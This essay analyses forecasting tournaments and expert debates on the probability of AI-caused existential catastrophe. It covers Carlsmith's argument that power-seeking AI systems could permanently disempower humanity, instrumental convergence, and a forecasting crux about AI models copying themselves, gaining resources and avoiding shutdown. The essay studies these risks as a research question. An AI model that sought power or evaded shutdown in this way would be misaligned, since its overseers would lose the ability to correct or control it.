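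Some participants saw careless answers. One who posts as Dogiv saw forecasters give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another forecaster, asked how many people would ever live in the future, gave a number below 100. Dogiv had put AI extinction at 22% during the tournament. Sergio, another participant, had seen answers at least as baffling and concluded that superforecasters had not been selected very strictly. A third, magic9mushroom, believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, although they did not consider themselves one. They described a teammate who thought extinction could happen only if God decided to end the world.

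A few absurd answers have little effect on a median. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-run questions, it found that taking the median improved accuracy over individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The suspicion of hype that McCluskey described would distort the median more if it was mistaken, because many forecasters shared it.

The participant who spent 90 minutes on a forecast wrote that they had engaged less than they wanted, mostly because of the effort involved and a steady loss of motivation. Everything took longer than they expected, especially reading up on an unfamiliar field. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had to work from their own notes. Other people's notes were hard to follow and often looked hastily written.

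The person who described the relaxed rules in the merged stage thought the two sides failed to converge more because of bias than because of fading effort. In this person's view, experts were inclined to rate the risks too high and superforecasters too low. The same person also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### Accounts of serious work, and of shallow experts

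One superforecaster gave a different account, saying that several people on their team wrote highly detailed and well-supported explanations and that most of the rest made an acceptable effort. The team discussed AI a lot and considered many theories and routes to extinction, but "it just didn't change people's minds". The same person doubted that many minds had changed about nuclear weapons or natural pathogens either, since everyone was working from the same basic information. On this account, the same reason would explain why views on AI didn't change.

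The participant sclmlw found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, but McCluskey thought people had little left to say by then. Both may be right about their own teams.

At least one superforecaster had a doctorate in machine learning, and their reasons for doubt showed knowledge of the subject. They argued that killing every human is extremely hard even for someone who controls every government, and that society adopts new technology slowly, as it did with the personal computer, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also argued that an AI would need power stations that ran without human workers if it was to outlast humanity. They expected several competing AI systems, some of which might offer people protection from others. Specialists have answers to these points, but they would need to make those arguments about AI rather than just tell this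 forecaster to spend more time on the subject.

Another superforecaster explained their estimate mainly by citing the 5,000-person threshold. AI was their chief concern, and they agreed with the experts' figure of about 3%, but they thought it could not be higher because so many people live in places that are hard to reach. A superforecaster could therefore share much of the worry about AI and still give a low estimate for extinction. A participant who saw the same danger but paid less attention to the definition might have given a much higher estimate.

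One participant agreed with McCluskey's criticisms of the tournament but also saw shallow engagement among the people worried about AI. The participant found that most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with substantial criticism of their position from writers such as Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who disputes common arguments for catastrophe. The participant thought the platform worked well enough for disagreements of degree, but not for fundamental disagreements like the one about AI.

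A biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. This did not affect the 3% median, which FRI took from AI experts alone, but it shows that an expert could also answer the AI questions with very little work. The same expert had tried to persuade superforecasters that advances in synthetic biology made a catastrophe more likely than they thought, and failed partly because the tournament's rules restricted the sharing of dangerous information. The superforecasters could not have heard the full argument however long they had listened.

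### Scott Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the effort objection in a July 2023 post about the tournament. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an archive of passages from his blog, includes a description of the XPT as a project that "was supposed to" develop consensus estimates of global dangers. Alexander took AI risk seriously, and the low figures bothered him. He argued that many participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, possibly including some of the AI experts, who might work on something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was probably not enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

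The records partly support this criticism. Few superforecasters had spent much time on existential risk in the previous year, and they had to divide their attention between AI and many other questions. But what the teams wrote suggests that participants had a chance to encounter the arguments about AI risk, although some may never have read their team's summary.

Alexander added that the superforecasters' actual arguments were the same ones he already dismissed from other people, which made it harder for him to take their forecasts seriously. A reader who has examined those arguments and found them bad may fairly give the forecasts less weight, but that is a judgment about AI rather than about how much effort the superforecasters made.

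He also cited forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, while OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to have already cost around $60 million. This suggests that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of investment in AI, but forecasting training costs is very different from forecasting extinction. Another commenter noted that forecasts of slow progress tend to be proven wrong earlier than forecasts of fast progress, so early results may make the experts look more accurate than they are.

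Several of Alexander's readers denied that the subject takes long to learn. One wrote that the case for AI extinction contains only speculation, with no seven-page proofs or eleven-dimensional strings. He or she added that a ten-year-old could understand the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity in pursuit of its goal of making paperclips. The same reader asked whether any expert had any idea how the first superintelligence would be made. Another was sure that participants knew the idea of AI extinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or at least from films such as *Terminator*, and did not find it plausible.

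These readers are right that the basic story is easy to grasp. But someone can understand the paperclip maximiser in five minutes without being able to judge how likely it is that real systems would behave that way, or that people would fail to stop them. That judgment may depend on technical beliefs that come out only in a longer conversation. McCluskey described a teammate who thought there was a great mystery about how an AI could understand cause and effect. After he pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they came to think that the problem might be solvable. He suspected that this teammate had similar doubts that the two of them never got to discuss.

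The example supports Alexander, because a targeted exchange changed the teammate's mind when general discussion had not. But another reader pointed out that the teammate's doubt had been reasonable. Pearl's methods calculate the effects of an action once someone has specified which things can influence which, and in 2023 researchers had no satisfactory way to learn that structure from raw data. So the example shows that a conversation can change a forecaster's mind, but not that the forecaster had been careless before it.

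### What a dozen accounts can establish

Perhaps a dozen of the 169 participants chose to comment, mostly on sites where many readers already cared about AI risk. People who found the tournament dull and forgot about it probably did not comment. People who had a grievance, or whose side looked bad in the headlines, had more reason to write than people who thought everything went well.

FRI also split participants into teams, so each person saw only a small part of the tournament. One participant may say that barely anyone argued and another that their team discussed AI at length, and both can be right. Together, these accounts would show that at least one team argued very little and at least one argued a good deal without changing its members' minds, but not how many teams were of each kind.

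Participants who were worried about AI and those who weren't both said that there were too many questions, that some people contributed little, and that the format did not suit deep disagreements. Because both groups made these complaints, the complaints are unlikely to be mere excuses for an unwelcome result. But they apply to the whole tournament, so they cast doubt on the experts' final figure as well as the superforecasters'.

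The largest gap in the evidence is how many hours each XPT participant spent on AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in FRI's follow-up project had each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours thinking about the topics. FRI has published no comparable figure for the XPT, even for all subjects together. The published records also don't show who read the experts' comments or who could have explained them.

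The XPT's data might still allow a partial test. FRI assigned the short-run questions at random, so some superforecasters must have received more questions about AI than others and had more reason to read about it. If that reading tends to raise estimates, those superforecasters should have given higher estimates for AI extinction by the end of the tournament. Prior worry about AI would not distort the comparison, because it didn't affect who received the questions.

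The test would be weak, because it would involve fewer than 90 superforecasters and because someone can study the cost of training runs without meeting any argument about danger. A null result would therefore be little evidence of how careful study of those arguments would affect forecasts. But according to *Deep Analysis*, the published paper comes with a replication package, and if the package records which questions each person received, anyone could run the comparison.

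## Superforecasters' reviews of one long argument for AI risk

In the XPT, it was largely a matter of chance whether a superforecaster met the full case for worrying about AI. In a second project, run by Good Judgment Inc. in 2022 and 2023, superforecasters had to read that case. The project used Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which argues over about 50 pages that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and puts the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to review the report and give their own probability for each step of its argument. Their final estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe was 1%.

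Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, funded the reviews and some further forecasts about AI under a $231,000 contract. If the funding put any pressure on the reviewers, it was presumably to agree with him.

### From solitary reviews to a team forecast

In September 2022, Good Judgment collected reviews from 21 superforecasters who had worked alone, 10 of whom called themselves AI experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters added their own judgments there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

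Some forecasters already treated reading this report as a sign of serious work. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, one of them gave little weight to Metaculus, a public forecasting site, guessing that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had done the equivalent of reading it. All 21 reviewers were assigned the report, so their exposure to the arguments varied much less than in the XPT, where one participant said people barely argued.

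The reviewers made all the published forecasts after reading the report, so we can't tell from them whether it changed anyone's mind. The nearest comparison is with the XPT, where superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% to human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The reviewers' first median was 0.3%, but they were forecasting a wider class of disasters, by an earlier date and through one particular route. The similarity is therefore only weak evidence that reading the report makes little difference.

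### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These would beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by acquiring power over people. The argument has six premises about the period before 2070, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

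| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers alone, 2022 | Final forecast, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
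| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total stated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology itself. Multiplying their final figures gives a 42% chance that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find safe ones much harder to make, compared with 21% from his figures. Even after the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, the estimates are close, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters therefore did not dismiss the subject as science fiction.

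Most of the gap comes from the step between a trillion-dollar disaster and humanity's permanent loss of power, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. He acknowledged that this is a big step, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But he thought a world that had let things go that far would be in dire trouble, and he was far from certain it would recover.

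This pattern fits poorly with the effort objection. If superforecasters gave low estimates because they had not absorbed the technical case for worry, they should have been most doubtful about whether anyone could build such systems or make them safe. Instead, they most doubted that people would fail to contain the damage. That depends partly on how governments and companies react to a crisis, which is closer to the questions forecasting tournaments have tested them on.

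A critic can answer that containment is also a technical matter. People can correct a system that is somewhat better than they are at hacking and persuasion, but perhaps not one that is vastly better and has copied itself widely. On this view, someone who gives 5% has nominally accepted the premise without imagining the opponent it describes. The worry is reasonable, but the critic then has to argue about how capable the systems would be, which hours of reading won't settle.

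The disagreement about whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe matters less, because replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise their multiplied total only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith used the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, and some people may think a world run by AI systems could still be good. He considered whether such a world would be a catastrophe largely a question of ethics.

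### Why the total was 1%

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median stated total was 1%. The main reason is that Good Judgment took the median answer to each question separately, and the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. One gives the steps 10% and 100%, another gives 100% and 10%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%. But their own totals are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median total is 10%.

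The mismatch can also go the other way. When the reviewers worked alone, their medians multiplied to 0.9%, while their median total was 0.3%. The stated totals better reflect what the group believed because they are direct forecasts of the conclusion.

Some forecasters may also have raised their totals on purpose. The survey included a warning about the "multiple stage fallacy", the idea that splitting a conclusion into many steps lowers the probability people give it. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, or may forget to assume that all the earlier steps have come true when they estimate the next one. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the conclusion's probability is about 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% would get about 26%.

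Carlsmith knew of this danger and rewrote his argument with three premises, which again gave about 5%. This was a weak check, since he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent. The fallacy would also lower his total as well as the superforecasters', so it can't by itself explain why theirs was lower.

The superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity will lose control of it and, by 2200, go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, not counting any caused by AGI that arrives after 2070.

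The 6% is also well above the 1% that superforecasters gave in the survey after the XPT, when they too assumed AGI by 2070. That survey covered only extinction by 2100. Superforecasters' estimates in closely related projects therefore range from 0.2% to 6%, depending on the deadline, the definition and the arithmetic.

### AI experts and generalists among the reviewers

If superforecasters gave low estimates because they knew little about AI, the ten who called themselves AI experts should have given higher ones. The individual forecasts from September 2022 are public, and they yield these medians:

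| Premise | AI experts (10) | Generalists (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can be built | 75% | 60% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 82% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 65% | 40% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 40% |
| Humanity loses power | 14% | 10% |
| The loss is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

The generalists' total is a range because three of them answered in words or gave alternatives, such as "20% or around 0%". Under any reading of those three answers, the AI experts' median was no higher than the generalists'. The AI experts were more worried than the generalists about making the systems safe, but less worried about what would follow.

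These groups are too small to support much more than that. The AI experts' totals ranged from zero to 15%. If they were a random sample of all superforecasters who would describe themselves as AI experts, a standard 95% interval for the median would run from 0.000002% to 7.7%. This comparison could easily miss a real tenfold difference between experts and generalists in either direction.

Even the large gap on the last premise might be luck. Three of the ten AI experts gave it at least 75%, compared with eight of the 11 generalists. If expertise made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 12 tries, and comparing the groups on six premises makes finding one more likely.

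The comparison also tests background knowledge rather than exposure to the case for worrying about AI, because both groups had the same report to read. The reviewers decided for themselves whether they counted as experts. The numbers show no sign that knowing more about AI raised a superforecaster's estimate, but they don't rule out a large effect.

### How closely the reviewers read

Seventeen of the 21 reviewers agreed to publish their reviews. Some answers show close attention to the text. One AI expert thought that "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, could mean two things, and gave a separate forecast for each meaning on every question. Someone skimming the report would probably have missed this ambiguity. Eli Lifland, a forecaster from outside the project, and the philosopher David Thorstad also asked for more clarity about the term when they reviewed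 the report for Open Philanthropy.

A generalist accepted almost the whole argument. This reviewer was certain that safe systems would be much harder to build and that unsafe ones would do enormous damage, but gave only a 20% chance that humanity would then lose power. The reviewer's overall risk estimate was 12%, more than twice Carlsmith's.

Another generalist didn't answer the question about how hard it would be to make systems safe, and gave a total of "well below .5%". Good Judgment's original data recorded several of this person's answers as 0.01%, and Carlsmith corrected them after reading the review. The reviewer may have given vague answers because they put in little effort, or because they refused to give precise numbers for things they thought nobody could estimate.

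Multiplying each reviewer's six answers gives a rough check on their total. Allowing for rounding, the two figures match for 13 of the 21 reviewers. Two of the AI experts gave totals far above the product. One said 5% when the answers multiply to 0.007%, and the other said 15% when they multiply to 0.4%. Each total equals that reviewer's answer on whether humanity would lose power, so the two experts may have copied that figure by mistake or misread that question as asking for the overall chance. Replacing their totals with the products would lower the AI experts' median from 0.15% to 0.07%.

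Most reviewers took enough care to give consistent estimates, which some XPT participants did not. Consistency doesn't prove that they understood the argument, since multiplying six guesses together would also give a consistent result. But they had at least read a case for worrying about AI. A former Metaculus employee recalled that many professional forecasters had almost no awareness of that case and no interest in grappling with it, which doesn't describe people who reviewed the report premise by premise.

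Other people who read the argument closely also disagreed about the risk. Open Philanthropy published reviews from 12 people outside the project, including AI safety researchers and philosophers. Their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate, expected civilization to respond so incompetently that it could fail to solve even a fairly easy safety problem. Thorstad, who gave the lowest, wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

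Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith thanked for comments on the draft, gave 0.4%. He thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he distrusted the report's reliance on the idea that AI systems have "objectives". His estimate is almost the same as the superforecasters' first median, and unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain it.

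Lifland's estimate was 30%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that the report should ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will deploy systems that could disempower humanity. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other factors, such as people misusing safe AI. The exchange suggests that readers who know the report well may disagree partly because they think it asks the wrong question.

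### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

By May 2022, before the superforecasters submitted their reviews, Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He said the reviews lowered his confidence somewhat, but not heavily. His estimate remained at least ten times the superforecasters' final total.

He gave three main reasons. The reviewers' written arguments had not moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' bare numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people who have considered AI risk are less worried than he is.

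The last reason is sound only if the superforecasters' answers were about as low as he had expected. Carlsmith admitted that he had not forecast them in advance, although he thought he would have guessed that they would be lower than his own. He also conceded that, to be consistent, he had to lower his estimate at least somewhat, to the extent that higher numbers would have made him more worried. Suppose he was at 10%, saw an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in lower than him, and would have risen to 14% if they had not. When they did come in lower, he should have dropped only to 9%, because he had already thought that result likely.

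His complaint about the written arguments is harder to assess, because he himself gave a reason to distrust it. He suspected that much of the disagreement came from how heavily people weigh the considerations, rather than which ones they know about. Weighing is hard to put into words, but it may be what successful forecasters do best. If so, a superforecaster's estimate could contain useful information that the written review lacks. But a bad forecaster could make the same defence, and only a record on similar questions would distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

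In the report, Carlsmith also acknowledged weaknesses in his own estimate. His central figure varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and the superforecasters' 1% is at the bottom of that range. He had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He added that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not easily correct.

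## The eight-week debate between skeptics and concerned experts

Unlike the reviews of Carlsmith's report, FRI's follow-up to the XPT took forecasts both before and after eight weeks of study and debate. It ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree settle on questions and methods and work through them together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed it partly to test the complaint that XPT participants had engaged too little (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, and their final forecasts were almost the same as their initial ones. A journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

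### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose 11 skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and who had impressed its staff or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group was 11 people FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of those it chose had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions. Scott Alexander had said that some of the XPT's experts might just make robot arms, a criticism that would be hard to make of this group.

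The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the results, thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because AI systems might seize power while the economy boomed and many people survived. Josh Rosenberg, who led the report, replied that FRI's concerned advisers had thought the definition would cover enough of what worried them. Still, a skeptic who came to fear a takeover that left most people alive would have had no reason to raise the forecast FRI tracked.

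FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and intervened when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 and would usually be known by 2030. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that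 participants spent about an hour on.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten, or 80 hours over the eight weeks. At least half the skeptics worked 80 hours or more. The concerned group's median was 31 hours, not far above the requested minimum of 24. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines.

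Only part of those 80 hours went into studying the case for worry. The calls and expert sessions took about seven hours, and the forecasts on cruxes would have taken about ten at the suggested pace. The rest went on reading, forum discussion and writing, and the skeptics generally chose to spend their extra time on their forecasts and explanations. Even so, the skeptics had far more guaranteed contact with concerned experts than superforecasters had in the XPT.

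### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives participants' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
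| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

Another skeptic changed a forecast only to correct a typo. The skeptics' mean fell even though their median rose, because the two skeptics with the highest estimates lowered theirs. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. In log-odds, the gap shrank by only about 8%.

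This is the most direct evidence so far against the effort objection. If the skeptics' estimates had been low because they hadn't engaged enough, 80 hours of work should have raised them noticeably. But only one skeptic's estimate rose by more than 0.1 percentage points, and nearly as many skeptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

FRI had no comparison group, so the large amount of AI news at the time could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, governments were starting to discuss regulation, and in May many leading figures in AI signed a public warning about extinction. With only 11 people in each group, one or two unusual members could also have shifted a group's median.

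### What participants said moved them

Most of the changes in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave policy as the reason, mostly because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%, the largest fall in the project. A fourth went from 65% to 55% because the forum discussions and short forecasts had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without people immediately dying out. A fifth had compared AI to early humans, whose arrival may have wiped out related species, and found that record less bleak than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

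Some skeptics did respond to arguments for worry. The one whose estimate rose most overall, from 0.4% to 1.1%, had come to fear a period in which AI systems had growing control over people but were not yet clearly superior, which might lead to conflict. Another raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That skeptic later lowered it to 2%, below their initial 3%, because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

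Other skeptics changed their forecasts for reasons unrelated to what they had learned about AI. One had been giving a higher number than they believed, partly because they disliked forecasting zero, and halved it. Another doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher, although their final estimate was still lower than their first.

One skeptic discovered on a call that their forecast broke the principle of conservation of expected evidence. They had said there was about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant their estimate was already too low, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", which brought it to one in a million.

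Participants did not always correctly predict what would change their minds. Members of the concerned group often said that particular new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates substantially when policymakers began paying attention.

On one question in the project, the concerned group's answer reversed when they spent more time on it. FRI asked participants how worried they would be if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In the ten-minute forecasts, this was one of the developments that would most increase the concerned group's worry. When they spent about an hour on it, the median member said it would lower their estimate, to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The longer exercise also used more careful wording, so extra time may not explain the whole reversal.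 But this group knew the subject best, so quick answers from experts are not necessarily reliable either.

Participants took enough care to keep their forecasts consistent. FRI checked 647 sets of forecasts and dropped only 13, which were either logically impossible or implied implausible certainty.

### Whether each group understood the other

At the end of the project, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments participants gave for the opposing side with the ones that side gave for itself.

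The lists were similar. Both groups said the best reasons for expecting low risk were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. Both said the best reasons for worry included the speed of progress, the difficulty of aligning AI systems, instrumental convergence, and commercial or political pressure to be careless. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote the case for worry so fully in the other side's voice that it included a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

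When the skeptics listed the concerned group's three best arguments, they left out the first one on that group's own list, as Alex Lawsen pointed out in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. The missing argument was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. It mirrors the skeptics' main argument. One concerned participant said the skeptics assumed success by default and multiplied the chances of everything that must go wrong, while the concerned group assumed failure by default and multiplied the chances of everything that must go right. A skeptic who missed this could list the other side's points accurately without seeing why they led to a 20% estimate. Or the skeptics may have heard the argument and not thought it one of the best three.

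FRI's test had other weaknesses. Its own staff judged how well the lists matched, and they did not ask participants during the project whether the other group understood them, only for a general opinion of that group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group misunderstood their arguments. FRI accepts that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

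The report's summary says the project found "moderate evidence" that the disagreement does not come from low engagement, weak participants or poor understanding, but its conclusion calls the same evidence strong. "Moderate" is the better description. The hours participants spent and their quality are well documented, but the test of understanding shows only that they could name the arguments, not that they could explain how the arguments work.

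### What still divided them

Both the skeptics and the concerned group expected AI to become highly capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the groups disagreed when FRI asked what year AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said never.

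In follow-up calls and written explanations, the skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even very capable AI might be unable to do some important tasks, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines may take much longer to match people's physical abilities than their mental ones, and AI developers may run out of useful training data. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, which the skeptics thought was about 20% likely and the concerned group 4%.

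The two groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country, which had recently scored about 5.7.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
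| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. On these numbers, the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will. But they may also expect different kinds of harm. Before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the routes to extinction add up to less than 0.1%, so nearly all of their 7.6% comes from lower well-being or large population losses. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to about 15%. FRI did not ask how much of the later risk was extinction, so the 30% and 40% do not show that the skeptics expect the same catastrophe a few centuries later.

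The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1%, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and gave more weight to multi-step reasoning. But even the concerned participants, who knew the arguments, interpreted the same event differently. If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, six of the eleven would think catastrophe less likely, because people had evidently kept powerful AI under control, while the other five would think it more likely, because such AI existed.

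The project's best crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The skeptics' median forecast was 1% and the concerned group's was 25%. The question's wording may explain part of this gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant renting computers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computers, which would be much harder.

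If testers did find these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise about tenfold, to 1%. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the skeptics had closed their minds. They wanted a demonstration, which no amount of reading in 2023 could have given them. Still, FRI calculated that settling the question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, mostly because the concerned group would lower its estimates slightly if testers found nothing.

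The groups also put little trust in each other's judgment. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared.

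### The argument from unmoved readers

David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in this project, questioned whether the groups had different views of evidence in general, and asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Ted Sanders, another commenter, suggested a more innocent reason for relying on long arguments. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past as evidence, but predicting a break with it requires explaining why, which takes several steps.

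Mathers thought that Sanders was probably right but that this didn't help the concerned group. Mathers reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so people should believe one only if it is unusually strong. Intelligent people with good forecasting records should find such an argument persuasive if they have spent many hours on it and have no particular reason to reject it. The case for high AI risk did not persuade the skeptics of anything close to the concerned group's view, so Mathers concluded that it was probably not strong enough.

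He added that bias was more likely on the worried side, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%. He would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had risen even to 1% or 2%.

Later comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's post made the argument more precise. The claim is only that the concerned group should have less confidence in an argument that fails to persuade careful readers. This does not require the superforecasters' own figures to be accurate, and it does not show that the risk is about one in 1,000. The claim is also weaker if the concerned group's argument depends on technical knowledge that the readers lack. Even a risk of one in 1,000 could justify spending far more on AI safety than the world does now.

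Several people objected that FRI had picked these readers because they were skeptical, which would make their failure to raise their estimates weaker evidence against the case for high risk. For example, someone might start out 50% confident that the case is sound. She might give randomly chosen superforecasters a 60% chance of clearly raising their estimates after 80 hours if the case is sound, and a 10% chance if it is not. If they don't raise them, her confidence should fall to about 31%. For people already known to doubt the case, she might put those chances at 25% and 5%, and the same result would lower her confidence only to about 44%.

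The defence was that XPT superforecasters, who were not selected for skepticism, had hardly moved either. The 1% cut-off was also not very strict, since the XPT superforecasters' median was well below it. But FRI recruited people based on their XPT forecasts, so anyone persuaded during that tournament to go well above 1% would probably not have qualified. The second project therefore mostly tested people who had already been through one round of persuasion without being convinced.

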